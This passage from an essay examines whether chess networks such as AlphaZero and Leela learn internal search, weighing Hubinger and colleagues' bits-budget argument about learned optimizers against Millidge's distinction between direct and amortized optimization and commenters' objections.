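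Their reason is that these games contain so many different situations. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Suppose training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ situations that each need a completely different policy. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a search that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation arises, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then receives

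$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

A learned search helps more when the task is more varied. For example, suppose $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With 10 situations, rules of thumb alone provide 1,000 bits each, and the best possible search raises this only to 1,002.5. With 1,000 situations, rules of thumb provide 10 bits each, while using the whole budget for search provides 100.

Applying this model to chess has the same problem as the argument from new positions. The model assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, but a rule about exposed kings helps in millions of positions. The effective number of situations is therefore much smaller than the number of positions, and nobody has measured it. Hubinger and colleagues also note that $x$ has an upper limit, because the trained network can do only a limited amount of computation. That limit is low for a network with 15 layers.

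Training may also produce internal search because it tends to favor compact solutions, and "search the tree, guided by rules of thumb" is a short description of a strategy that works in every chess position. But gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never find a search that only works once most of its parts are in place. Look-ahead may be easier to learn, because even a single attention head that carries information back from a likely future move can improve the network's choice of move.

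Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on running time to make learned search less likely, because training under such limits favors preparing answers in advance. A policy network has a fixed limit on running time, but no penalty for using all its layers. They also suggest that a network gains less from learning its own search when the program around it already searches, as AlphaZero does.

The idea that external search reduces the network's need to calculate internally only partly fits AlphaZero. During play, the search corrects many of the network's mistakes. But training rewards the policy for matching the search's output in a single network evaluation, not for the strength of the combined program. A longer search produces targets that depend on more distant consequences, which strengthens the training incentive to calculate internally.

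The networks trained since 2019 do not clearly confirm or refute the prediction about chess. Leela's policy network plays at master level or better, but the evidence that it searches internally is weak. The phrase "something like a tree search" is also too loose to test unless one specifies how many lines the network must consider. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no precise general definition.

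Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* instead distinguishes between direct and amortized optimizers. A direct optimizer, such as MCTS, works out a solution for each situation it faces. An amortized optimizer, in Amos's sense, maps the situation directly to an answer. AlphaGo combines the two by using a learned network to guide a direct search.

The difference matters most when more computation becomes available. A direct optimizer can use it to examine more of the tree and, given enough, will find the best move. An amortized optimizer can only use it to fit its training data more closely, so the data and the network's ability to generalize still limit its answers. Millidge therefore expects amortized systems to behave more predictably in new situations and to be less likely to improve suddenly.

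Millidge thinks amortized training could produce a direct optimizer inside the network, but that a powerful one would be difficult with current designs because they run for a fixed number of steps, without loops or support for branching. The estimates for 15 layers support this view for a search of around 600 nodes, but not for a small, selective one. One commenter on the essay objected that nobody knows what architecture direct optimization needs, and that feed-forward networks can represent a very wide range of procedures.

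Another commenter questioned the limit set by the training data, since a developer can also use computation to produce more and better data. AlphaZero does this through search, a direct optimizer that keeps generating new examples for the amortized network, so the network can keep improving without searching internally.

A third objection is that the two kinds of optimization are not separate categories. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they are the ends of a spectrum. Chess programs fit this description well. A network that only recognized patterns would be at one end and a search with no learned evaluation at the other. One-ply value lookup and AlphaZero's guided search would fall in between, as would a policy network that follows a few likely lines before choosing a move.
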